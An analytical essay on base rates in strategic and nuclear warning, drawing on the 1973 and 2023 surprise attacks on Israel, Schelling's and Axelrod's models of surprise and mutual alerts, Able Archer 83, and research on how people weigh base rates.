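Suppose ten independent reports arrive, each three times as likely before an attack as otherwise. An analyst who starts with a prior of one in 10,000 and weighs the reports correctly will reach an 86 percent probability of attack. Another analyst starts with one in 100 but finds a harmless explanation for every report and gives each a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. That analyst will reach 2.6 percent, despite starting with a prior a hundred times higher.

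Harmless explanations are often right. If an adversary holds an exercise every autumn, ordinary troop movements in autumn should have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The mistake is to use the exercise to explain activity that an exercise would not normally involve.

### Israel in October 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about 2 p.m. on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that Israel's leaders began to expect all-out war only early that morning. It mainly blamed the heads of Military Intelligence, whose research department was the only body in the country that evaluated intelligence.

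The department held to what Israelis called "the conception", the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not launch an all-out attack without Egypt. *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*, from the Israeli research institute INSS, shows that the belief also had political roots. In a speech that July, Defence Minister Moshe Dayan stressed that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union wanted a war. Israeli leaders thought Egypt depended too heavily on Moscow to defy it.

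Gawrych explains in *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* that President Anwar Sadat wanted a limited military success to break a diplomatic deadlock. Egyptian troops planned to cross the Suez Canal and stay within 15 kilometres of it, where ground-based missiles could protect them from Israeli aircraft. The conception was reasonable for a war that Egypt hoped to win outright, but this plan did not require Egypt to bomb Israeli airfields.

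Israel had already had at least one alert that came to nothing. In November 1972 Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. According to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, put the chance that Egypt would try to cross the canal "close to zero". Prime Minister Golda Meir was less sure: "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." Sadat put off the plan, and the ceasefire on the canal held.

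Signs of war appeared again in the spring of 1973, and Zeira again thought an attack very unlikely. In Gawrych's account, the government called up some reservists anyway, at great cost, and no war came. Because Zeira had been right in May, senior commanders questioned his estimates less that autumn.

*The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* (2013) disputes this version, using the minutes of government and general staff meetings. It argues that Israeli leaders did not think war was imminent in May, and that the army called up the reservists for an Independence Day parade. The real cause for concern was the arrival of Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft in Egypt in April, which met the conception's condition for war. The government then ordered the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer, but the order had little effect when the time came.

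The minutes are better evidence than later memories of why the army called up reservists, though commanders may still have remembered May as a false alarm. Either way, two alerts without an attack should not have reassured anyone much. Suppose analysts had thought there was a 30 percent chance that Egypt was planning a war and that, if it was, each alert had a one in five chance of being the real start. Two alerts without an attack would lower the 30 percent only to about 22 percent.

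The signs in September were stronger. By the end of the month, almost the whole Syrian army had moved into positions from which it could attack. Israeli pilots had shot down 12 Syrian aircraft on 13 September, so Israeli leaders expected some retaliation, which could explain the build-up. Egypt was holding its annual exercise, which it had announced well in advance and used as cover. But the Agranat Commission found that the deployment was unprecedented in size and in how the forces faced the front. Military Intelligence still explained it as an exercise in Egypt and a defensive deployment in Syria.

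Late on 4 October, Israeli intelligence learned that the Soviet Union was sending planes to evacuate its officials' families from Egypt and Syria. Gawrych writes that nobody at a meeting of senior commanders the next morning could adequately explain the evacuation. Zeira's confidence wavered, but he fell back on the conception. Another report arrived at 4:45 that afternoon. The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* describes it as firmly indicating an imminent attack. Military Intelligence still rated the probability of war as "low" or even "lower than low".

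By then, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in the research department thought war was certain or highly likely, but the leaders who read the official estimate did not know that these analysts disagreed with it. Keinon, in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*, reports that Military Intelligence had reprimanded an officer for warning that Syria would attack.

The wording of the estimates made matters worse. In testimony published by Ynet, a witness, apparently the chief of staff, David Elazar, explained that "slim chances" meant "will not happen" in the army's terminology. He had agreed that the probability was low, but thought it was the highest since 1967. "Slim chances" could not convey that the risk had risen, because the phrase covers both one in 20 and one in a million.

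Ashraf Marwan, an adviser to Sadat, met the head of Mossad in London, and his warning reached Israel at 4 a.m. on 6 October, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*. The warning moved the official estimate from "low probability" to near certainty, according to Israel State Archives' *The Yom Kippur War October 1973*. If "low" meant 1 percent and near certainty meant 95 percent, the warning alone would have needed a likelihood ratio of about 1,900 to justify the change, and few human sources are that reliable. More probably, it led analysts to take seriously the earlier reports that they had explained away.

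The message said the attack would come in the early evening, about four hours later than it did. The Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out* recounts that at 8:05 a.m. Meir was still discussing with her advisers how many reservists to mobilise. The first reservists were only just reaching their bases when the war started. Zeira had promised enough warning for an orderly call-up, and the army had relied on this so completely that it had no detailed plan for the regular forces to hold both fronts alone. Because of the promise, commanders could also mistake the lack of a warning for evidence that no attack was near.

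The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel’s Surprise in the 1973 War* questions the standard explanation and traces it to the Agranat Commission's five members. Investigators who already know the outcome can easily pick out the reports that turned out to be right. But the size of the deployment and the Soviet evacuation were unusual even at the time.

### The attack of 7 October 2023

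Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza fifty years and a day after the 1973 war began. The Israeli military published a summary of its investigations into the attack in February 2025. According to the summary, intelligence officers believed that Hamas was deterred and preferred calm, and they gave priority to Iran and Hezbollah. They had obtained versions of Hamas's plan for a mass invasion years earlier but thought it unrealistic. They expected Hamas to cross the border in at most about eight places, but it had prepared more than 60 routes.

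The night before the attack, the services noticed that people in Gaza had activated dozens of Israeli SIM cards. This had happened before without an attack, so this sign alone deserved only a modest likelihood ratio. The Shin Bet sent a notice of unusual activity and senior officers conferred, but they did not put the forces on the border on full alert. In November 2025, a panel led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, which reviewed the military's investigations, concluded that the military had high-quality intelligence but failed to turn it into a warning.

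The belief that Hamas was deterred was harder to test than the conception of 1973, which named a condition analysts could check. Years of relative quiet were almost as likely if Hamas was preparing in secret as if it had been deterred, so the quiet should have changed the estimate very little. The military and the Shin Bet were investigating themselves, and outsiders can't check their summaries against the classified evidence.

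### The dispute over surprise nuclear attack

In their June 2018 War on the Rocks article *Bolt Out of the Blue*, Frank Nuño and Vaughn Standley argued that US nuclear warning had a similar weakness. Nuño was a US naval officer with experience in nuclear command and control, and Standley managed research on detecting nuclear explosions from space. They blamed the assumption that war would follow a slow build-up. In large exercises, which planners script months in advance, political tension rises, commanders raise the alert level and extra staff arrive before any missile is launched. Nuño and Standley wrote that many watch officers did not believe in a surprise attack and would look for harmless explanations of a warning, as US officers did at Pearl Harbor.

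They also describe what insiders call "the silent sensor syndrome" in the system that detects nuclear explosions. If the software requires several sensors to detect an explosion before it issues a report, it will miss more explosions, just as a warning system that required reports from both satellites and radar would miss more missile attacks. A crisis prior cannot correct this error, because the crew never receives a report to reassess.

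In *Prove It*, McDonnell (2018) replied eight days later that advocates had asserted the danger of surprise attack without demonstrating it. He doubted that a hostile leader would take the risk, because US missile submarines would survive and could destroy any attacker. He also warned that training for surprise could make crews too ready to launch by mistake. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US policy document that prompted the exchange, had not compared the two risks.

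An earlier War on the Rocks article asked whether the fear of surprise attack had faded because of a new view of world politics or because US forces had become more survivable. The reason affects when analysts should revise the base rate. If a surprise attack is unlikely because US submarines would survive it, analysts should raise the base rate after a breakthrough in tracking them, even when relations are calm.

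Neither side gave figures, but the best policy depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose there are two serious false alarms a year and the risk of attack is one in a thousand a year, so crews face 2,000 false alarms for each attack. Suppose also that new training leads them to recognise ten more attacks in every hundred, but to believe one more false alarm in every hundred. They would then believe 200 more false alarms for each additional attack they recognised. If the risk of attack were 1 percent a week, that figure would be only about 0.4. On these assumptions, McDonnell has the better case in calm periods, but Nuño and Standley's argument is much stronger in a crisis.

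The expectation that a long build-up would precede an attack helped Soviet officers dismiss false alarms. According to Podvig, it was also one reason the Soviet military kept its bombers off continuous patrol and stored its shorter-range nuclear weapons apart from their delivery systems. These practices made accidents less likely but left the forces less ready for a surprise attack.

### Remedies

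A floor under the prior keeps it above zero, whatever the estimate from analysts or automatic systems. The table uses different floors with the satellite and radar reports from the first example, which have a combined ratio of 4,950. The last column assumes 10,000 launches a year.

| Lowest prior allowed, per event | Probability of attack after both reports | Rate of attack that the floor implies |
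|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 33% | One a year |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | One in 10 years |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% | One in 100 years |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0.05% | One in 1,000 years |

A floor high enough to make these reports alarming would imply far more nuclear attacks than anyone expects. A floor is useful for preventing a probability of zero, but it can't replace a crisis prior. It also would not have helped much in 1973, when analysts were misreading the evidence.

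Analysts can treat surprise attack as a separate hypothesis. Suppose the prior probability of attack is one in a million, and one attack in ten would come without a build-up. Analysts would see no signs of a build-up before 1 percent of the other attacks, but 90 percent of the time if a surprise attack or no attack was coming. If they saw no signs, analysts who assumed that every attack follows a build-up would lower the probability to one in 90 million, while those who included surprise attack would lower it to about one in nine million. If evidence with a likelihood ratio of a million in favor of attack then arrived, the first group would put the probability at 1 percent and the second at 10 percent. The one-in-ten share is a judgement, but leaving out surprise attack amounts to assuming a share of zero.

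Devil's advocates, whose job is to argue against the accepted view, have a weaker record. Israeli Military Intelligence created a unit for this after 1973, and it still existed in 2023. By then the Shin Bet and the military were both assessing Gaza, whereas Israel had relied on a single evaluating body in 1973. Neither safeguard prevented the 2023 surprise attack. Nuño and Standley want a "red team" to plan exercises that simulate surprise attacks at short notice. These might at least show how crews react, but Nuño and Standley offer no evidence from trials.

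Scheduled reviews also failed in 1973. Arye Shalev, who ran the research department, told the Agranat Commission that he had been willing to reassess the conception from time to time, but the commission found that his evaluations never departed from it. The government revised its expectations that spring, but this did not change how analysts interpreted the reports in September.

A more promising rule would have analysts write down in advance what a harmless explanation predicts. In September 1973, they could have listed what they expected to see during an Egyptian exercise. The list would not have included a Soviet evacuation, so the evacuation would have been harder to dismiss.

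Leaders can also prepare for an attack they consider unlikely. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* credits Elazar with doing this on 5 October, when he put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front despite Zeira's estimate. Gawrych believes the extra tanks saved the Golan Heights from capture. But Elazar did not mobilise the reserves that day, and he and Dayan overestimated how well the regular army could hold out without them.

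## How an adversary can shift the base rate a defender assumes

The probability of a nuclear attack, unlike the rate of pneumonia among a hospital's patients, depends on the choices of an opponent who knows that the defender is estimating it and who may gain if the estimate is wrong. An opponent planning a surprise attack wants the estimate to be low, while one seeking concessions without a war may want it to be high.

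### Lowering the estimate

An attacker can make its preparations look ordinary by holding frequent exercises, as Egypt did before October 1973, by giving reassurances, or by repeatedly starting to mobilise and then stopping. Each exercise that ends quietly is some evidence of peaceful intentions, but the evidence is weaker if a deceptive adversary would be willing to wait through many exercises before attacking. Suppose analysts begin with a 5 percent probability that an adversary plans to attack under cover of an exercise. If such an adversary would have a one-in-five chance of attacking during each exercise, ten quiet exercises lower the analysts' probability to 0.6 percent. If the chance is one in 50, they lower it only to 4.1 percent.

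In *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, Axelrod (1979) models how long an adversary should wait before using a resource for surprise, such as a double agent, a broken code or a sudden change in standard procedure. Using such a resource usually reveals it, so its owner has to decide whether the present stakes justify the risk of losing it. In Axelrod's model, the best policy is to wait until the stakes reach a certain threshold and then act.

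Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, adapted the model to computer attacks and gave the value of such a resource as

V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

Here s is the stakes in the current period, T is the threshold, and G(T) is the average gain when the stakes reach T. Persistence, P, is the probability that an unused resource will still work in the next period, and stealth, S, is the probability that a resource will still work after it is used. A gain one period from now is worth w times as much as the same gain today.

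An adversary could probably exploit a long habit of harmless exercises only once, so S is 0. If the habit would otherwise last indefinitely, P is 1. The table applies the formula to this case with w at 0.9 and six equally likely levels of stakes. The stakes rise evenly from 1 to 6 in one column and double at each level from 1 to 32 in the other.

| Lowest level at which the adversary acts | Value, stakes rise evenly | Value, stakes double |
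|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 12.2 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 17.0 |
| 5 | 4.6 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 21.3 |

When the stakes rise evenly, the adversary does best by acting at either of the two highest levels. When a rare event matters far more than the others, the adversary should wait for the highest level. The defender would then collect a long record of harmless exercises, which would mislead it in the confrontation that mattered most. Axelrod concludes that leaders may be overconfident about predicting their opponents just when the stakes become large. He also thinks better observation technology may increase the potential for deception, perhaps because analysts rely more on activities they can see clearly.

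The model treats the stakes as given, but in a crisis the adversary's actions help to determine them. It also assumes that surprise brings a gain, but a nuclear attack on a country whose missile submarines would survive might bring none, however high the stakes. The model is therefore more useful for judging old evidence than for predicting an attack. An indicator that was reliable in quiet years may not be in a crisis, because a patient adversary would have had no reason to falsify it earlier.

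### Raising the estimate to win concessions

A threat of nuclear war is hard to believe if carrying it out would be suicidal. The economist Thomas Schelling thought a state could instead threaten to create a risk of war that neither side fully controlled. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) gives the example of exposing both sides to a 1 percent risk of disaster for each week the opponent refuses to comply. If all of that risk came from a missile attack, it would equal the crisis risk in the earlier examples, where a serious alarm had a 21 percent chance of being real.

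According to Schelling, a government can't create this risk just by announcing that it was 2 percent ready for war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. It has to do things that make everyone less sure of keeping control, such as putting forces on alert.

Alerts affect both the base rate and the false-alarm rate. Schelling (1960) wrote in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that on extraordinary alert, misunderstandings and false alarms become more common and are "more likely to be interpreted as significant". More frequent false alarms should make officers more sceptical of any one alarm, but the greater tendency to see alarms as significant makes them less so. A state that uses an alert to extract concessions therefore runs an extra risk that its opponent will mistake a harmless launch for an attack.

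In October 1969 President Richard Nixon secretly ordered US forces to raise their nuclear readiness. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, explain the order as a signal to Moscow and Hanoi that Nixon would do whatever was necessary to end the Vietnam War. But FAS's *Purpose of 1969 Nuclear Alert Remains a Mystery* reports that State Department historians with full access to the classified record could not definitively explain the alert. Even the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US military officer, had not been told its purpose.

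Soviet analysts would have had trouble reading such a signal. *The Madman Nuclear Alert* reports that military commanders resisted some of the orders, carried out others only in part, and carried out some more vigorously in ways that suited their own organisations. An observer who treated every aircraft movement as a message from Nixon would have inferred his intentions partly from the habits of the US military. Analysts should have given each movement a likelihood ratio closer to 1 than if Nixon had chosen it.

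On 27 February 2022, three days after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, President Vladimir Putin publicly ordered Russia's deterrent forces into a "special regime of combat duty", a term with no clear public definition. The defence ministry reported extra staff at command posts. US officials said they saw no reason to change their own alert level, and the Pentagon postponed an intercontinental missile test to avoid a misunderstanding.

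The announcement was weak evidence of an attack because Putin also had a strong reason to make it if he only wanted to keep NATO out of the war. But even weak evidence changes the probability of an attack. Suppose a state raises its alert level before 90 percent of attacks and in 30 percent of confrontations in which it plans no attack. The alert then triples the odds of an attack. If the prior probability is one in a thousand and a sensor report has a likelihood ratio of 99, the alert raises the probability from 9 to 23 percent.

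### Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A homeowner with a gun meets an armed burglar at night. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he fears that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether such fears could reinforce each other and turn a small initial probability of attack into a large one.

In the game that Schelling uses to test the idea, each side scores 1 if neither attacks and 0 if both do. A side that attacks by surprise scores h, and its victim scores −h. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it should not, for example through an accident or irrational leadership. If that probability is p for the opponent, waiting is better than attacking as long as

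p < 1 − h

With h at 0.5, the limit is 50 percent. If each side has a 20 percent chance of attacking when it should not, waiting is worth 0.64 to each and attacking is worth 0.40, so both wait. If that chance is 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.10, so both attack.

Schelling found that mutual fear does not gradually raise the risk of attack in this game. If both sides can see that neither probability exceeds the limit, neither has a reason to worry that the other will attack out of fear, and the risk stays the same. If either probability exceeds the limit, both sides attack. The limit depends on the advantage of surprise. If h were 0.95, a 5 percent risk would be enough to make both sides attack.

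A multiplier does appear if fear makes people more likely to shoot instead of making them recalculate. It also appears when rational governments rely on imperfect warning systems. A government that becomes more worried about an attack will accept weaker evidence to avoid missing one, which makes it more likely to attack on a false alarm. Its opponent sees the greater danger and lowers its own standard of evidence.

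Suppose, as a simplification, that each side's probability of attacking is a basic risk a plus a fraction k of the other side's probability. If k is less than 1, both probabilities settle at a/(1 − k). With a basic risk of 0.1 percent, that is 0.2 percent if k is 0.5 and 1 percent if k is 0.9. If k reaches 1, the probabilities never settle. Schelling's more general condition for stability is that the product of the two sides' reactions is less than 1.

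### Four rounds of mutual alerts

Suppose two countries take turns raising their alert levels, and each treats every step by the other as unprovoked and triples its estimate of the odds of attack. After four rounds, the estimated odds have risen by a factor of 3⁴, or 81. A prior probability of one in a thousand has become 7.5 percent, although no sensor has detected a launch.

The factor of three came from comparing a state planning an attack with a peaceful one when neither has been provoked. But a peaceful state will usually respond when its rival goes on alert. If it would respond 85 percent of the time, and a state planning an attack would respond 90 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.90/0.85, or 1.06. The table compares the results of the two calculations. The alarm columns assume sensor evidence with a likelihood ratio of 99.

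| Rounds of alerts | Prior, every alert counted as unprovoked | After an alarm | Prior, only the first counted as unprovoked | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 9% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 23% | 0.3% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.9% | 47% | 0.32% | 24% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 73% | 0.34% | 25% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 89% | 0.36% | 26% |

Most of the 7.5 percent arises because each country raises its alert level, sees the other respond, and treats that response as new evidence of an attack. A larger increase is justified if the adversary does something that a frightened but peaceful state would not do, or if it began raising its alert level before it could have known about the defender's alert.

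The defender is also justified in raising its prior if its own alert has made the adversary more willing to strike first. If there is a 0.2 percent chance that the alert has turned a peaceful adversary into an attacker, the prior rises from 0.1 to about 0.3 percent. An unprovoked alert would produce the same figure, but when the defender's own alert caused the increase, the defender may be able to lower the figure again by standing down.

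A chain of this kind may have occurred during the 1973 war in the Middle East. Acton writes that US officials wrongly believed the Soviet Union was sending nuclear warheads to Egypt. Their mistake helped cause a US nuclear alert, which may in turn have led the Soviet Union to begin its own. Anyone in Washington who took the Soviet alert as confirmation would have been treating a reaction to the US mistake as evidence.

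Launch crews can make a similar mistake. In *Loose Cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls that during that alert he waited "expectantly" in a launch bunker for the order to fire. After hundreds of hours in simulators, his crew had learned to expect the order. They could infer from the alert what their own commanders had decided, but very little about Soviet plans.

### How alarmed Soviet leaders were by Able Archer 83

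In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, a command-post exercise in which staff rehearsed the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet forces took unusual precautions, including raising the readiness of nuclear-capable aircraft in East Germany and Poland. Historians and intelligence officials still disagree about whether Soviet leaders feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

The main official case for serious alarm is the 1990 review by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which gave the "hair trigger" warning about 1983. It relied on the aircraft alerts, other military measures and the KGB's search for signs of attack under RYAN. A US intelligence estimate of May 1984 had instead concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles is also sceptical. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), he draws on Warsaw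 Pact archives to argue that Soviet intelligence followed NATO's Able Archer 83 exercise closely and understood what it was.

The aircraft alerts can't settle the question, because a cautious military might take the same steps while thinking an attack very unlikely. The sceptics are persuasive on this point, because the Soviet Union had watched earlier exercises in the same annual series, and its leaders made no known preparations on the scale expected if they had thought war was days away. But regional commanders may have been more worried than the Politburo, and the most relevant Russian military records remain closed.

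When Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned of the heightened Soviet readiness, he recommended against raising the US alert level in response. The advisory board judged that the officers involved had acted correctly, but on instinct and without proper guidance. A matching US alert would have given Soviet commanders more apparent evidence that an attack was coming if they were already frightened, and might have started a chain of unnecessary alerts even if they were only being careful.

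### Models that set priors from indicators

A model that calculates a crisis prior from troop movements, communications and public statements gives an adversary a new way to influence the estimate, because the adversary produces much of the data. Machine-learning researchers study this problem as strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, treats it as a game in which one player publishes a decision rule and the other can then change its own measurements at a cost. The paper gives the example of a school that finds that children from homes with many books do well. If the school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could buy books without making their children any better prepared.

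Suppose a warning model uses six independent indicators, each present in 60 percent of cases before an attack and 20 percent of other cases. Each indicator has a likelihood ratio of 3 when present and 0.5 when absent. In the table, the prior is one in a thousand and the adversary is preparing an attack.

| What analysts see | Combined ratio | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|
| All six indicators present | 729 | 42% |
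| Adversary suppresses three, and the model counts their absence as reassuring | 3.4 | 0.3% |
| Adversary suppresses three, and the model ignores their absence | 27 | 2.6% |

If an adversary can hide a warning indicator, a defender can ignore the indicator's absence, but this recovers only part of the lost evidence. A state seeking concessions could also make an attack look more likely by displaying indicators that are easy to produce. More data may not help, especially if several indicators depend on one source that the adversary controls. Analysts also have no confirmed nuclear attacks that would show them when an indicator has stopped working.

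Retraining on recent data creates another problem when a model's predictions change the behaviour it is meant to predict. *Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, shows that repeated retraining settles on a model if the data respond weakly enough to its predictions, but it may not settle on the best one available. The requirement for a weak response resembles Schelling's stability condition. If a high estimate leads the defender to go on alert and the adversary responds, the next version of the model will be trained on movements that the previous version helped to cause. Developers should therefore record the defender's own alert level alongside each indicator.

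### Defences against manipulation

The simplest protection is to limit how fast the prior may move, but it is safer to let the prior change freely and require people to review any sudden movement. If the prior could rise by no more than a factor of three a day, false indicators would take seven days to raise it from one in a million to one in a thousand, instead of one night. But a genuine crisis can develop faster than that, as it did in the last hours before the 1973 attack on Israel, and an attacker who knew the limit could plan around it. A slow campaign of reassurance would also stay within the limit. Any such limit should never apply to new sensor evidence.

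Indicators that are hard to fake give better protection because they keep the likelihood ratio away from 1. Calling up a large part of the workforce is a heavy burden for a state that is bluffing, but a state preparing for a long war may be worse off without the call-up. But a burdensome step such as dispersing missiles is consistent with fearing an attack as well as planning one, so the burden alone does not reveal the motive. A missile force that is always ready to launch may also give few hard-to-fake signs before a surprise attack.

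An adversary can reassure a defender most convincingly by giving up some capacity for surprise in a way the defender can verify. Schelling finds that in some versions of his game, a country gains by paying to improve its opponent's warning system. Both sides might also gain by agreeing to demand stronger evidence before responding to an alarm, though neither could easily check how the other would interpret its data in an emergency. Schelling (2005) argues in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* that such cooperation can improve a country's military position and need not mean renouncing its military policy. Axelrod suggests implementing treaties in stages with roughly equal stakes, so that breaking the agreement never suddenly becomes worthwhile for either side.

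Launch notifications make a defender more likely to assume that an alarm has a harmless cause. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of launches of long-range and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. An adversary could use a false notice to disguise an attack with one missile, but the notice would not explain hundreds of missiles or a trajectory towards a capital.

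A reliable notification system also makes a missing notice more alarming. Suppose attackers send a matching notice before 10 percent of attacks. If 95 percent of harmless launches have a notice, a missing notice is 18 times as likely with an attack as with a harmless launch (a likelihood ratio of 0.90/0.05). If compliance improves to 99 percent, the ratio rises to 90. A notice that never reaches the radar crew, as probably happened with the Norwegian rocket in 1995, is therefore more dangerous than it would be in a system that people often ignored, and governments need to confirm that notices have reached the crews.

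Hotlines let leaders explain an accident or ask about a military movement, but an attacker would also deny that an attack was under way, so a denial alone has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A call is more useful if it leads to something the other side can check. Schelling proposed keeping observers ready to go wherever a host government invited them in an emergency and report what they saw. He also wanted governments to plan a "synchronized relaxation" in advance, because once both sides are on alert, each may fear that standing down first would expose it to attack.

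## Who should set the base rate: crew, model or political authority

A warning system needs a base rate to turn sensor evidence into a probability of attack, so a government has to decide who sets that rate. Engineers can fix the base rate in the software or build a model that updates it from indicators such as troop movements. The warning crew can adjust the detector's output to account for the crisis. Or the detector can report only a likelihood ratio, and intelligence officials or political leaders can set the base rate.

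### Four arrangements compared

| Who sets the prior | Speed | Information available | Accountability | Exposure to bias | Risk of double counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers, fixed in the model | Immediate | What they knew at the last software release | The office that approves the software | Peacetime assumptions persist in a crisis | Low if they document the prior, high if not |
| A model, from indicators | Seconds to minutes | Any indicator that reaches the computer | Weak, because nobody chose the figure | Badly weighted or manipulated indicators | High, because officers see the same intelligence |
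| The warning crew | Minutes, during the alarm | Sensor faults and recent alarms, but little diplomacy | The officers on duty | Stress, habit and expectation | High, because leaders may adjust again |
| Intelligence or political authority | Hours to set, immediate to apply | Intelligence, diplomacy and the country's own plans | A named official | Political pressure and groupthink | Low if the ratio uses only sensor data |

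Engineers can thoroughly test a prior that is fixed in the software, and every user gets the same one. But a prior chosen for peacetime would make the reported probability too low in a crisis. Changing the prior could also be slow. According to Hayes, STRATCOM gives one office "strict control" of the missile-warning architecture and procedures, which it exercises partly through review and configuration boards. Boards like these would leave a clear record of who approved a new prior, but they exist to prevent uncoordinated changes, and a crisis might require several changes in a day.

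A model can update the prior overnight in response to a mobilisation, but people still have to choose its assumptions. Blum and Paté-Cornell's model of the Pearl Harbor crisis separates beliefs about the adversary's intentions and capabilities from the incoming signals, and both from the leader's preferences. If a basic assumption changes, such as who leads the adversary, an analyst has to restart the model with new probabilities. Blum and Paté-Cornell leave aside how to reconcile analysts who disagree. An adversary may also manipulate the indicators, and poor collection rules can corrupt them, as they did in the KGB's RYAN programme.

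Horowitz and colleagues expect countries that doubt their ability to retaliate after an attack to be the most willing to accept the risks of automation. Those countries may also be the least able to check an automatically updated base rate, and they would have the strongest reason to act on it quickly.

A warning crew knows things that nobody else does, for example that a radar produced the same false track the night before. Most of this knowledge concerns the quality of the evidence, so it belongs in the likelihood ratio. Crews know much less about the adversary's intentions and will judge them differently, so the same reading could produce very different attack probabilities on different shifts. The probability could also jump when another commander takes over the assessment. Under the instruction Hayes describes, STRATCOM's commander does so if the responsible command cannot make the assessment.

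Intelligence officials and political leaders have the broadest information, including what their own forces have done to provoke the adversary. They have to set the prior before an alarm, because anyone who had already seen the alarm would find it hard to disregard it when judging how likely an attack was. The prior also needs an expiry time. Reporting the evidence separately from the prior would help allies too. The US warning system supplies data to the Canadian government and a British space operations centre, and each government could combine the same likelihood ratio with its own prior.

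Political leaders can also bias the base rate. They may avoid recording a high prior in case it leaks, or want a high one to justify an alert. In October 1973, Israel's leaders read a single official estimate that concealed disagreement among the analysts. Reporting a range of priors, with dissenting estimates attached, would make such disagreement harder to hide.

Officials could act faster if they approved a short list of priors in advance, such as one in a million, one in 10,000 and one in 100. If the correct prior fell within that range, the nearest one on the list would be off by at most a factor of about ten. If officials kept the peacetime prior of one in a million, it could be off by a factor of 10,000.

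A separately set prior seems the best of the four arrangements. It makes a named person responsible for the figure, and the crew does not have to invent one during an alarm. The software should still contain a documented peacetime prior in case officials fail to set one or let theirs expire.

### How well people adjust for base rates

Leaving the adjustment to a crew is a greater concern because people do it poorly. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1973) told one group of volunteers that some personality descriptions came from a set of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another group that the numbers were reversed. Both groups read the same descriptions and estimated the probability that each person was an engineer. The first group's estimates averaged 50 percent and the second's 55 percent. Under Bayes' rule, the odds should have differed by a factor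 of 5.4, so the second group's average should have been about 84 percent.

The volunteers understood what a base rate was, because they used it correctly when they had no description. But when they read a description with no useful information, they ignored the base rate again and answered about 50 percent. Psychologists call this base-rate neglect.

Professional training gives only limited protection against ignoring the base rate. *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results* (Casscells, Schoenberger and Graboys, 1978) reports a survey of 60 doctors and students at Harvard Medical School. They were asked how likely a person who tests positive is to have a disease that affects one person in a thousand, if the test has a false-positive rate of 5 percent. The answer is about 2 percent, but only 11 of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95 percent. An officer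 who takes a detector's 0.99 at face value in peacetime makes much the same mistake.

People reason better with counts than with probabilities. Hoffrage and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences*, gave 48 doctors problems in both forms. The doctors reasoned correctly in 10 percent of the problems stated as probabilities and 46 percent of those stated as counts. Even with counts, more than half of the answers were wrong, but a warning display could easily use them.

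Other experiments found that people give too little weight to new evidence. In *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (1968), Ward Edwards describes two bags of poker chips, one 70 percent red and the other 30 percent red. An experimenter picks a bag at random and draws 12 chips, replacing each one, and eight are red. The probability that the chips came from the mostly red bag is 97 percent, but most people say 70 to 80 percent. Edwards estimated that people needed two to five observations to change their minds as much as a single observation should have.

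Neglecting the base rate and underweighting the evidence seem like opposite errors, but one person can make both. Grether (1980), in *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model*, tested for this by giving each part of Bayes' rule its own weight:

log(posterior odds) = a × log(likelihood ratio) + b × log(prior odds)

Under Bayes' rule, the prior and the evidence each have a weight of 1. Grether's subjects generally gave the prior less weight than the evidence. The table shows what would happen if an officer gave both an illustrative weight of one half when the likelihood ratio is 99.

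| Prior | Correct probability of attack | Officer's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 24% |
| 1 in 20 | 84% | 70% |

This officer overestimates the danger a hundredfold in peacetime and underestimates it in a severe crisis. The odds should rise about 53,000-fold between the first and last rows, but the officer raises them only about 230-fold.

Observers show a similar reluctance to adjust in experiments on detecting faint signals. They have to decide how strong the evidence must be before they report a signal, a standard psychologists call the criterion. If signals occur in 10 percent of trials and misses and false alarms are equally bad, observers should report a signal only when the likelihood ratio exceeds 9. The criterion should fall to 1/9 if signals occur in 90 percent of trials. In such experiments, which Green and Swets discuss in *Signal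 Detection Theory and Psychophysics* (1966), observers usually move their criterion in the right direction but not far enough.

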